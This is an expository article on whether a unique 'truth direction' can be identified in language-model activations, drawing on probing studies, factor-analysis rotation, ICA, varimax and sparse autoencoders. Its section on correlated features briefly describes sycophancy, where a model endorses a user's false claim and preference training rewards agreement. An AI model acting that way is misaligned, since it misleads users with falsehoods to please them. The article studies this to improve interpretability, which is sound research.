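# Can a unique truth direction be identified among correlated features in a language model?

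## What a truth direction is and what it would take to identify one

A truth direction is a direction in a large language model's internal activation space, with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers look for one because a language model can output a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and a measurement from inside the model might show which statements it treats as true, whatever text it produces. Since 2022 they have found many directions that separate true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but it is much less clear what those directions represent. In the text models learn from, true statements also tend to be predictable and widely accepted, and a direction that tracks either property can separate true from false nearly as well. Whether the data can single out one direction as the truth direction is a question of identification. Statisticians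 have studied this problem at length for factor analysis, a method that explains correlations among measured quantities by a few unobserved ones.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model reading "The city of Paris is in France." splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use this sentence as an example in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They read the activation at the closing full stop because the last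 token is the only one that can draw on all the others.

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs a set of true and false statements through the model and stores the activation h of each one with its label. A fitting procedure then chooses a weight vector w, also 4,096 numbers long, so that the score

s = w · (h − μ)

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. Here μ is the average activation in the training set, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler procedure takes the mean activation of the true statements, subtracts the mean of the false ones, and uses the difference as w. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. The direction in which w points is what researchers then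 call the truth direction.

Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. They compare two probes by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so a cosine of 0.3 between two probes is far above chance, even though the angle between them is more than 70 degrees.

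Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to classifiers that researchers trained on word vectors in 2015 to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Collin Burns and colleagues, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, and Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced probes for truthfulness in 2022 and 2023. Burns and colleagues replaced labels with the logical relation between a statement and its negation. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that such probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler datasets, on which probes for larger models generalized from one topic to another. The dispute was still going on in 2026. Poulis and colleagues concluded that claims of a universal truth direction hold more narrowly than earlier work had suggested, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines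 how much of truth a single direction can capture. More favourably, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the wording of the statements alone predicts their truth hardly better than chance on most of the usual datasets, so surface wording cannot explain why the probes generalize.

### Four candidate features

Any property that correlates with truth in the training set could explain a probe's success. Truth is one of the four candidates that matter most for what follows.

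Truth here means whether a declarative statement fits the facts. Marks and Tegmark use the word in this sense and exclude related ideas, such as the correctness of an answer or honesty about an opinion.

Text probability is the probability a model assigns to the words of a statement, each given the words before it. This differs from the probability it assigns to the claim being true, and the two can diverge when a statement is negated. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false.

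Agreement is whether a statement matches the beliefs of the user, a persona the model is playing, or people in general. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that repeats the claim agrees with the user but says something false. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief.

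Sentiment is the positive or negative emotional charge of a text, or its valence. The Paris statement has almost none. "The earthquake destroyed the hospital" is strongly negative, whether or not it is true. People also use "sentiment" loosely to mean stance, calling a text positive when it favours something. According to *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024), models' sentiment labels match emotional valence more closely than stance, though not perfectly.

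### Why the four go together

A language model first learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and writers place Paris in France far more often than anywhere else. Correct completions therefore tend to be probable. In Marks and Tegmark's affirmative statements about cities, a statement's truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to it. Inserting "not" into the same statements changes the correlation to −0.63.

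True and false statements may also cluster by document. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examines news articles in which annotators had marked the factuality of each event mentioned. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from one article were both false about twice as often as independence would predict. This evidence is indirect because labels of this type record whether an event happened according to the text, so a correct report that a meeting never took place would count as "false". Clustering is still plausible, since some sources are more reliable than others. Sources also differ in style, from formal encyclopedias to casual social media posts. A model could therefore predict text better by tracking the kind of writer, and with it truth, topic and tone together.

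Sentiment gets mixed up with truth partly through negation. In the Amazon reviews that *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used as training data, 64% of the negative reviews contain a word like "not" or "never", compared with 30% of the positive ones. The words used to judge claims also carry sentiment, since "correct" is a more pleasant word than "incorrect". *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) derived an axis from one model's verdicts on value statements. Positions along it correlated at 0.964 with an axis for the valence of single words, and at 0.995 with an axis for the truth of simple statements about alphabetical order. The model was giving a verdict in each of these tasks, so the shared axis may partly reflect the answer it was about to give. Either way, anyone probing those activations for truth would have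 trouble separating it from sentiment and assent.

Assistant training then links truth to agreement with the user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human judgements of which of two responses is better and train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that, other things equal, matching the user's views and being truthful each made a response more likely to be preferred.

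Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often raters preferred the more validating of two responses than the less validating one, separating cases where the user was right from the rest. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the gap was 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, it was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. Raters therefore did not reward agreement evenly across datasets and types of claim. But even if raters reward agreement because the user is correct, training on their preferences could teach a model a broader link between agreeing and reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer this as an implication of the preference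 data and did not trace it in a model's activations.

### Decodable, encoded, used

Discussions of truth directions can easily conflate three claims. The weakest is that truth is decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover the true/false label from the activations. A high AUROC on statements outside the training set is good evidence for this claim, but for little beyond it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that decoding a model's refusals from a layer does not show that the layer represents or computes refusal.

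A stronger claim is that one particular direction encodes truth, so that if a statement's truth changed and its other features stayed fixed, the activation would move along that direction. Being able to decode truth doesn't establish this, because truth could be encoded along more than one direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued in 2024 that truth is encoded in a two-dimensional subspace, where one direction tracks truth in general and a second tracks it with opposite signs in affirmative and negated statements.

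The claim that matters most in practice is that the model uses the direction, meaning that later layers compute with it and changing the activation along it changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov describes experiments that give this concern some support. Probes could learn to predict a linguistic property from a model's activations even when researchers had trained the model on data where that property was useless for the task.

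Showing that a direction affects a model's output also doesn't establish that the direction encodes truth. Language models are built to produce probable text, so a direction that encodes text probability would very likely affect the output too.

### What "identified" means

A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. A direction w need only be identified up to sign and scale, because doubling w leaves every ranking unchanged and reversing it only swaps which end stands for "true". Joshi and colleagues describe identification using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. If one such set contains a truth direction, a text-probability direction and mixtures of the two, the evidence has not identified a truth direction, however accurate the probe is.

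Klein proves in two lines that accuracy alone cannot identify a unique truth direction. Let T be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and let N be 1 or 0 according to a second feature, such as whether the text is probable. Suppose one probe's score equals T and another's equals T + 0.4N. The second probe gives false statements 0 or 0.4 and true statements 1 or 1.4. Every true statement still scores higher than every false one, so both probes have an AUROC of 1, yet the second score changes with N even when T stays fixed. Any weight on N between 0 and 1 gives the same result. A larger test set scored in the same way would not distinguish these probes, since all of them would get a perfect score. Klein also found differences between equally accurate probes in experiments on properties other than truth. In three of four settings, probes of equivalent accuracy differed up to several-fold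 in how strongly they responded to the correlated feature.

In Klein's example, a researcher could still separate the two scores by finding statements that differ in N but have the same T. Sometimes no such statements are available. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can label only claims whose truth is settled and unambiguous. For these claims, "true" coincides with "true and easily verifiable online" and with "accepted by the scientific community". The candidate labels are then identical on every training example, which is called perfect aliasing, and no fit to those examples can distinguish between them. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own data cannot distinguish true statements from widely believed ones.

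A fitting procedure generally returns the same direction each time it is run, but this does not identify a unique truth direction in the model, because different procedures can return different directions. Marks and Tegmark sketch a situation where this happens, which a small numerical example can illustrate. Suppose activations have only two entries, truth adds (1, 0) to them, an unrelated feature adds (1, 1), and all four combinations are equally common. The difference of means is then (1, 0). Logistic regression, run for long enough, settles on the direction (1, −1), which ignores the unrelated feature and separates the classes perfectly. The two directions are 45 degrees apart.

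Both answers are defensible in this toy case, since truth moves the activation along (1, 0), while (1, −1) is the better direction for predicting truth from the activation. But the example stipulates which feature is truth, whereas a real dataset has only labels. If the true statements in a training set are also the widely believed ones, both procedures return the same vectors whether the label is called "true" or "widely believed". To give a direction a single meaning, researchers need statements on which the candidate features differ, or an assumption strong enough to exclude the other candidates.

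## Why a factor model does not fix its own axes

Charles Spearman started factor analysis in 1904. He found that school pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed a single unobserved factor, general intelligence, to explain it. Later psychologists allowed several factors and found that infinitely many sets of factors explain the same correlations equally well. Singling out one set takes further assumptions, and in factor analysis we can count exactly how many. A researcher looking for a truth direction has the same problem, with activation coordinates in place of school marks and truth, text probability, agreement and sentiment in place of mental abilities.

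### The model and its spare freedom

The factor model is one equation:

x = Λf + ε

In the factor model x = Λf + ε, x is an activation with p entries, after subtracting the average activation. The researcher observes only x. The vector f holds the values of K factors for a statement, such as how true it is and how probable its wording is. Λ is a p × K matrix of loadings, with one column per factor. Each column is its factor's encoding direction, because x moves by that column when the factor rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The remainder, ε, is uncorrelated with the factors, and its entries are uncorrelated with each other.

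Write Φ for the covariance matrix of the factors and Ψ for the diagonal matrix of leftover variances. The covariance of the activations is then

Cov(x) = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Now take any invertible K × K matrix M. Replace the factors by f* = M⁻¹f and the loadings by Λ* = ΛM. The two changes cancel, since ΛMM⁻¹f = Λf, and every activation stays exactly as it was. The new factors have covariance M⁻¹ΦM⁻ᵀ, and putting this into the formula gives

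(ΛM)(M⁻¹ΦM⁻ᵀ)(ΛM)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ.

Statisticians call this replacement a rotation, even when M also stretches and skews the axes. The freedom to rotate exists even when the covariance is known exactly, so a larger sample can't remove it. The algebra also holds for distributions that aren't normal. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) write the model with normal distributions but note that they do so only for convenience.

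The data can still determine the subspace that the columns of Λ span. With two factors, this subspace is a plane in activation space, and every choice of M gives two axes in that plane. According to the notes *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015, last revised 2025), any reason to prefer one set of axes has to come from another source of knowledge. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, in a setting with many labelled tasks, the meaningful target is the subspace rather than any particular set of axes within it.

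Factor analysis of real activations has the same limit. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions and fitted a ten-factor model in each. They point out that such a fit identifies a subspace, but the individual axes depend on an extra convention. They also had a language model describe a sample of the axes from the text at each end, after checking its labels against those of graduate students. Both the students and the model could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. A mixture of two meaningful features will often look meaningful too, so a clear theme, such as true statements at one end, is weak evidence that the data determine that axis.

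### A truth axis that turns by 31 degrees

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and encodes only two features, truth and agreement, with no noise. Each feature has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The encoding direction is (1, 0) for truth and (0, 1) for agreement, so each coordinate also has variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.6.

A second researcher prefers uncorrelated factors. Liu and colleagues note that factors can always be made uncorrelated, because the loadings can absorb the correlation. For example, the first factor can have loadings (1, 0.6) and the second (0, 0.8). The first coordinate then has variance 1² + 0² = 1, the second has variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and their covariance is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, as in the first description. But the axis that the second researcher would call truth points along (1, 0.6), 31 degrees away from (1, 0).

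The two researchers agree about which statements are true, since the first factor has the same value on every statement in both descriptions. They differ about the second factor, which is agreement for the first researcher and (agreement − 0.6 × truth)/0.8, the part of agreement that truth doesn't predict, for the second. Raising truth while keeping the other factor fixed therefore leaves agreement unchanged in the first description, but raises it by 0.6 for each unit of truth in the second. Pushing activations along (1, 0.6) changes truth alone in the second description, but also changes agreement in the first.

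Many other pairs of axes fit equally well. The table gives a few of them, with every factor scaled to unit variance.

| First axis | Second axis | Correlation of the factors | Angle of the first axis from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0° |
| (1, 0.6) | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 31° |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.6, 1) | 0 | 0° |
| (0.95, 0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0 | 18° |
| (0.89, 0.89) | (0.45, −0.45) | 0 | 45° |

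In the last row, the first factor is an equal mix of truth and agreement, and the second is the difference between them. The covariance alone gives a researcher no reason to prefer the first row to the last.

### Counting the restrictions

The matrix M has K² entries, so determining it takes K² restrictions. Setting every factor's variance to 1 provides K of them, which fix the lengths of M's columns but not their directions. Fixing the directions takes the remaining K(K−1) restrictions, which is 2 for two features (one for the angle of each axis) and 12 for the four candidate features.

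Assuming that the factors are uncorrelated adds K(K−1)/2 restrictions, one for each pair of factors, which halves the number still needed. With four features, 6 more are needed. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes how ruling out more transformations generally requires stronger assumptions.

Truth and agreement are correlated, so a model that assumes uncorrelated factors misrepresents them. Suppose the second researcher adds one more restriction, that the second factor has no effect on the first coordinate. Then only the loadings (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8) fit, up to sign. The restrictions now identify the axes, but the truth axis is still 31 degrees off because the assumption of uncorrelated factors is false.

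The researcher in this example followed a standard rule, which Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, trace to work by Anderson and Rubin in 1956. Under this rule, the first observed variable depends only on the first factor, the second depends on the first two factors, and so on. Moran and Aragam object that the rule gives the first few variables a special status that may not be justified. The toy example supports their objection, because which feature the rule recovers correctly depends on the arbitrary numbering of the coordinates. If the two coordinates are swapped, the rule returns the third row of the table, which has the truth axis right and the agreement axis wrong.

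The psychologist L. L. Thurstone wrote in 1947 that requiring mental traits to be uncorrelated was as unnecessary as requiring height and weight to be. A model that allows correlated factors needs a different source for all K(K−1) restrictions.

### Known zeros

Psychologists usually get them from loadings they believe to be zero. A personality questionnaire has questions written to measure sociability and others written to measure anxiety, and its designers may be willing to assume that some answers do not depend on some traits at all. Karl Jöreskog gave conditions under which such zeros are enough, first in 1969 and then, after James Dunn had shown the first version to be insufficient, in an addendum of 1979. For correlated factors they are:

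1. Each column of Λ has at least K−1 loadings fixed at zero.
2. For each factor, take the rows where its loading is fixed at zero and delete that factor's own column. What remains must have rank K−1.
3. Φ is a proper correlation matrix, with every factor's variance equal to 1.

A short argument shows why the first two conditions work. Any rotation replaces the truth column with a weighted sum of all the columns. In the rows where truth has a loading of zero, the new truth column must also be zero. The old truth column contributes nothing to those rows, so the other columns in the sum must cancel out there. If the table formed by these rows has rank K−1, they can cancel only if each has weight zero. The new truth column is then a multiple of the old one, so its direction hasn't changed.

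Identifying truth among four features requires three variables that do not depend on truth. The rank condition also requires those three to respond to text probability, agreement and sentiment in sufficiently different ways. Three variables that all responded to agreement alone would fail, because any multiple of the text probability or sentiment column could be added to the truth column without changing its three zeros.

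Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, prove that a pattern of this kind is sufficient to identify correlated factors in a wide class of models, including those with yes-or-no responses. They also prove that it is necessary when a researcher fixes the minimum of K(K−1) zeros. Each factor therefore needs at least K−1 observed variables known not to depend on it. The Big Five personality model, which has five traits, would need 20 zeros, four per trait.

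Having the required number of zeros is not enough to fix the axes. Cui and Xu give an example with three uncorrelated factors, which need three zeros. The first factor's column has one zero, and the second and third factors' columns each have a zero in the same row. Those two factors can still be rotated into each other, because any mixture of them is also zero in that row.

They also show that K−1 suitable zeros in one column fix that column's direction, even if the other columns are not fixed. Fixing the truth direction alone would therefore take 3 restrictions, and the remaining 9 would be needed only to fix the other axes.

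Jöreskog's conditions leave the sign of every column of loadings free, so a model with K features has 2ᴷ equivalent solutions, or 16 when K is four. Peeters (2019), in *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric* (first published in 2012), notes that many texts nevertheless follow Jöreskog in citing the conditions as sufficient for a unique solution. Peeters adds a fourth condition, that one loading in each column must be strictly positive or strictly negative. This correction matters little for a truth direction, since a few labelled statements show which end is "true". It matters more when software averages over many possible solutions, because solutions with opposite signs can partly cancel.

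The data can confirm the zeros only in a limited sense. A minimal set of zeros chooses one rotation of the unrestricted model, which fits exactly as well as every other rotation, so no test of fit can reject it. Zeros beyond the minimum restrict the covariance, so a test can reject them. But even if the test does not reject them, infinitely many rotated versions of the loadings have none of those zeros, and *Factor Models in Statistics* points out that these fit equally well. The justification for believing that the zeros mark the right axes has to come from knowledge of how the variables arose.

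### Nobody designed the coordinates

The analogy with questionnaires is weaker here. A psychologist can justify fixing a loading at zero by pointing to the wording of a question, but nobody designed the coordinates of an activation. Training adjusted all 4,096 of them together to predict text, and no researcher can explain why truth should have no effect on, for example, coordinate 1,733.

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect such coordinates. A language model computes the probability of the next token from dot products between a vector for the context and a vector for each possible token. Multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix A and every token vector by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all the dot products, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged. Earlier work proved a converse. If two models have vectors with the same number of entries, give the same next-token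 probabilities and use every dimension of their vector space, then an invertible linear map connects their context vectors. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to models whose vectors have different numbers of entries.

So a coordinate that does not depend on truth in one model could depend on it in another model that produces identical text. The theorem covers only the final vectors, and any one trained model has definite coordinates, some of which may happen not to depend on truth. But the task of predicting text gives no reason to expect such coordinates, and a researcher would still have to identify them. Angles are not fixed either, because an invertible map can turn two perpendicular directions into a pair 31 degrees apart. However, any such map preserves whether some direction separates true from false.

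The restrictions therefore have to come from elsewhere. One option is to assume something about the factors themselves, such as that they are independent or sparse. The other general remedy, according to Moran and Aragam, is to collect richer data from different environments. In one of their examples, geneticists disable a chosen gene and measure what else changes in the cell. A probe researcher can't edit "truth" directly in this way but does choose which statements the model reads, and this choice is the main source of restrictions on truth directions.

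In the example of truth and agreement, if a researcher picks two statements that differ by one unit in truth and not at all in agreement, the activation moves by (1, 0), which is truth's encoding direction. The second description can reproduce this move only if its first factor rises by 1 and its second falls by 0.75. Its second factor therefore can't be agreement, which the researcher held constant. With four features, the two statements would have to match in text probability, agreement and sentiment. That makes three restrictions, the same as the number of zeros that truth would need in Λ.

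Pairs in which truth stays fixed and agreement changes show what a truth score should ignore. They are therefore evidence about the reading direction, but they do not fix truth's encoding direction. In both descriptions the first factor is truth itself, which stays constant across each such pair, so the 31-degree difference would remain however many pairs a researcher collected.

Pairs of statements that differ only in truth are hard to make. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Italy" makes the statement false, but also less probable and less widely believed. If two candidate labels always change together in the training data, the data contain no pairs in which only one of them changes.

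Changing the mix of statements can also turn an axis by a large amount, even when the model itself stays the same. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, the correlation between truth and log-probability is 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. Suppose a model encoded truth and text probability along perpendicular directions of equal length. The procedure that turned the truth axis by 31 degrees in the toy example would turn it 40 degrees towards text probability on the affirmative statements and 32 degrees the other way on the negated ones. A researcher would report two truth directions about 73 degrees apart, although the encoding was the same.

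### Scores that stay uncertain after the axes are fixed

Even if a researcher knows Λ, Φ and Ψ exactly, the factor values of individual statements are still not determined. This problem is called factor score indeterminacy, and the mathematician Edwin Wilson noticed it in 1928. It arises because the model has p + K unobserved variables (K factors and p residuals) but only p observed ones.

Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, explains what this freedom consists of. Let f̂ be the best linear estimate of a factor from the observed variables, and let ρ be its correlation with the factor. The estimate has variance ρ², which is less than 1, while the factor has variance 1 by assumption. Something has to make up the difference, so the factor must have the form

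f = f̂ + u

where u has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with everything observed. The model puts no other condition on u. If f̂ + u is a valid set of scores, then f̂ − u is one too, with the same loadings and the same fit. The correlation between the two is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

and Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that no valid pair can have a lower one. When ρ² = 0.8, the estimate has a correlation of 0.89 with the factor, which most researchers would be pleased with, and yet two equally valid sets of scores may have a correlation of only 0.6. At ρ² = 0.5 they can be entirely uncorrelated. Johnson works through a case with four tests whose loadings on one factor are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. There ρ² is about 0.74 and the minimum correlation is 0.48, so one version of the factor may predict only 23% of the variance of another.

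Even when the axes are fixed, the position of each statement along them is uncertain. People often confuse this problem with rotation, which concerns which axes to draw in a known subspace. Testing more people, or running more statements through the model, doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because it exists even in the whole population, but observing more variables can.

With a single factor, the minimum correlation rises quickly as variables are added. Each variable contributes its squared loading divided by its leftover variance. If S is the sum of these contributions, then ρ² = S/(1 + S). A standardized variable with a loading of 0.5 contributes 0.25/0.75, or one third. Twelve such variables give S = 4 and ρ² = 0.8, the case above with a minimum correlation of 0.6. With a hundred such variables the minimum is 0.94, and with 4,096 it is 0.9985.

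Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, proves the general result for several correlated factors. The indeterminacy vanishes as the number of variables grows without limit, provided that the number of factors stays finite and each factor affects a fixed share of the variables. The non-zero loadings, weighted by how little noise their variables carry, must also stay above some positive bound, which can be very low. A growing number of weak indicators is therefore enough to determine a factor, while adding irrelevant variables to a few strong indicators is not.

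It is an open question whether activations meet these conditions. A model with 4,096 coordinates has plenty of variables, and the theorem would suit a truth feature spread thinly over most of them, but not one confined to a dozen. Topic, grammar and tone also make coordinates vary together, so they act as factors too. Peeters assumes fewer than half as many factors as variables, and a model that represented more than 2,048 features in 4,096 coordinates would break that assumption.

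Statisticians disagree about how much the indeterminacy matters. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity and that researchers should simply report it as such. Peeters agrees that they should report it but argues that the problem remains, because the best estimate still lacks the properties that the factor has in the model.

A probe's score is a linear function of the activation, like f̂, so it contains no undetermined part. Later layers receive only activations, so a component u that had no effect on any of them could not affect what the model writes. A researcher who wants to know what the model computes with may therefore lose little by ignoring u, but one who treats the score as a measurement of some truth variable behind the activations can't ignore it and needs ρ² to be high.

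Even a perfect ρ² would not solve the rotation problem. The two-feature example had no noise, and both researchers had the same truth score for every statement, yet their truth axes were 31 degrees apart.

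## Assumptions that fix the axes without labels

Every rotation of the factors fits the covariance of the activations equally well, so the covariance cannot identify a truth axis. Other properties of the activations can, if a researcher assumes something about how the activations arose. In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) prove that, in general, a transformation of the factors is possible only if the model allows both the resulting loadings and the resulting distribution of factors. An assumption about either one can therefore rule out rotations, and most of the assumptions researchers have tried don't require statements labelled true or false.

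### Independent factors that are not normal

If two independent factors both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that independent variables have this symmetry only if they are normally distributed. With any other distribution, the cloud has corners or spikes that show where the axes lie.

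Independent component analysis (ICA) treats data as a mixture of independent factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give its basic form as x = As, where the entries of s are the factors, A is an invertible matrix, and there is no noise. If at most one factor is normally distributed, the distribution of x determines the columns of A up to their order, sign and scale. ICA first makes the coordinates of the data uncorrelated with variance 1, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then chooses the rotation that makes the factors as far from normal as possible. This works because a mixture of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to normal than the variables themselves.

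A true/false label takes only two values, so it is not normal. But truth is not independent of text probability, agreement or sentiment, and this dependence can lead ICA to the wrong axes. In the earlier two-coordinate example, truth and agreement have a correlation of 0.6. If each is either 1 or −1, they have the same value on 80% of statements. A common version of ICA measures non-normality by kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3. The procedure computes the squared difference between each axis's kurtosis and 3, and selects the pair of uncorrelated axes with the largest sum.

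The best pair is truth plus agreement and truth minus agreement. Their kurtoses are 1.25 and 5, so the squared differences from the normal value of 3 add up to 7.1. The uncorrelated pair closest to truth and agreement scores only 4.1. The mixed pair scores higher because truth minus agreement is zero on 80% of statements, which is far from normal. ICA would therefore return an axis 45 degrees away from truth, no matter how many statements the researcher collected. If truth and agreement were independent, the same procedure would recover both exactly.

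Moran and Aragam describe later work that allows correlated factors if each factor's variance is greater than its covariance with any other factor. The example meets this condition, since 1 is greater than 0.6, but every rotation still fits its covariance. These results must therefore also restrict something else, such as the loadings.

### Rotating towards sparse factors

Psychologists had a similar procedure long before ICA. Henry Kaiser introduced varimax in 1958, and it is still the most popular way to rotate factors. If z_iℓ is the score of statement i on rotated factor ℓ, and there are n statements, varimax chooses the rotation that maximizes

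Σ_ℓ [ (1/n) Σ_i z_iℓ⁴ − ((1/n) Σ_i z_iℓ²)² ].

Varimax maximises a total that is large when each factor is close to zero for most statements and far from zero for a few. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) shows that if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, varimax recovers them up to order and sign. Any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has such a kurtosis. For decades, textbooks reported that varimax made factors easier to interpret but said that data could not support one rotation over another. That objection depends on the factors being normally distributed. In plots of components from 300,000 *New York Times* articles, streaks radiated at odd angles before rotation, and varimax aligned them with the axes.

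In a set of factual statements, sentiment might meet the kurtosis condition because most of the statements are neutral, but truth usually does not. Probing datasets tend to have about as many true statements as false ones, which gives the truth label a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Varimax therefore rotates its axes away from the truth direction. Even if truth and agreement were independent and both evenly balanced, varimax would return their sum and difference, which each have a kurtosis of 2.

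A yes/no label has a kurtosis above 3 only if the rarer answer makes up less than about 21% of cases. If a researcher discarded false statements at random until they made up a tenth of this dataset, varimax would start returning truth and agreement themselves, even though the language model had not changed.

Rohe and Zeng's model allows for correlated factors by including an extra matrix between the factors and the loadings, which can account for the correlations. Varimax can then recover the loadings if they behave like independent draws from a distribution with high kurtosis. For activations, this would mean that truth strongly affects a few of the 4,096 coordinates and barely affects the rest. We have no reason to expect this from a model trained to predict text, just as we have no reason to expect Jöreskog's zeros.

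### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder applies the idea of sparsity to thousands of features at once. It is a small neural network that approximates each activation x as

x̂ = Dz + b

where the columns of D are directions called atoms, and the code z gives the strength of each atom. D has more atoms than the activation has coordinates, but only a few entries of z may be non-zero for any one activation. In one experiment by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, there were 4,096 atoms for activations with 768 coordinates, and 40 atoms were active at a time. Researchers train the network to make x̂ close to x and then look at which texts activate each atom.

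Several theorems give conditions under which the atoms are identified. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in an extreme case, where almost every activation contains only one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per activation, but limits their number and requires their directions to be nearly orthogonal. Nelson and colleagues prove that two separately trained autoencoders will reach nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if:

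- both reconstruct the activations with little error;
- the atoms in any two observed codes, taken together, are nearly orthogonal;
- no two atoms always occur together;
- the strengths of the active atoms vary over a continuous range.

This guarantees that the result is reproducible, which is necessary for finding the features the model really uses but does not guarantee it.

These conditions allow features to be correlated, which ICA does not. Truth and agreement can have a correlation of 0.6 as long as each sometimes occurs without the other. Perfect aliasing violates the conditions, because "true" and "widely believed" would then always occur together. Sparsity is also doubtful for these features. Every factual statement has a truth value and some text probability, so neither feature is ever absent in the way the topic of chess is absent from most texts.

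The condition about continuous strengths matters because, without it, a sparser solution can contain a mixture of features. Suppose truth and agreement are each simply present or absent. With a correlation of 0.6 and both evenly balanced, 40% of statements have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only truth, and 10% have only agreement. An autoencoder with one atom for truth and one for agreement uses an average of 1.0 atoms per statement. Adding a third atom for "true and agreed with" reduces the average to 0.6. The truth atom in this sparser solution still points in exactly the right direction, but it is active on only a fifth of the true statements. If the strengths of truth and agreement varied independently, a single atom could not replace both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar failure in real autoencoders, called feature absorption. An atom for words starting with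 S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific atom for that word includes part of its direction.

In practice, the atoms an autoencoder learns often depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 atoms on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the atoms appeared across seeds. For the small model Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues modified a standard autoencoder to let atoms have negative strengths. This raised the overlap between the sets of atoms that two runs activated on the same input from 0.40 to 0.63, where 1 is complete agreement. A more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data. On Pythia it had the lowest reconstruction error, but the overlap fell to 0.38, so a better fit to real activations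 did not make the atoms more reproducible.

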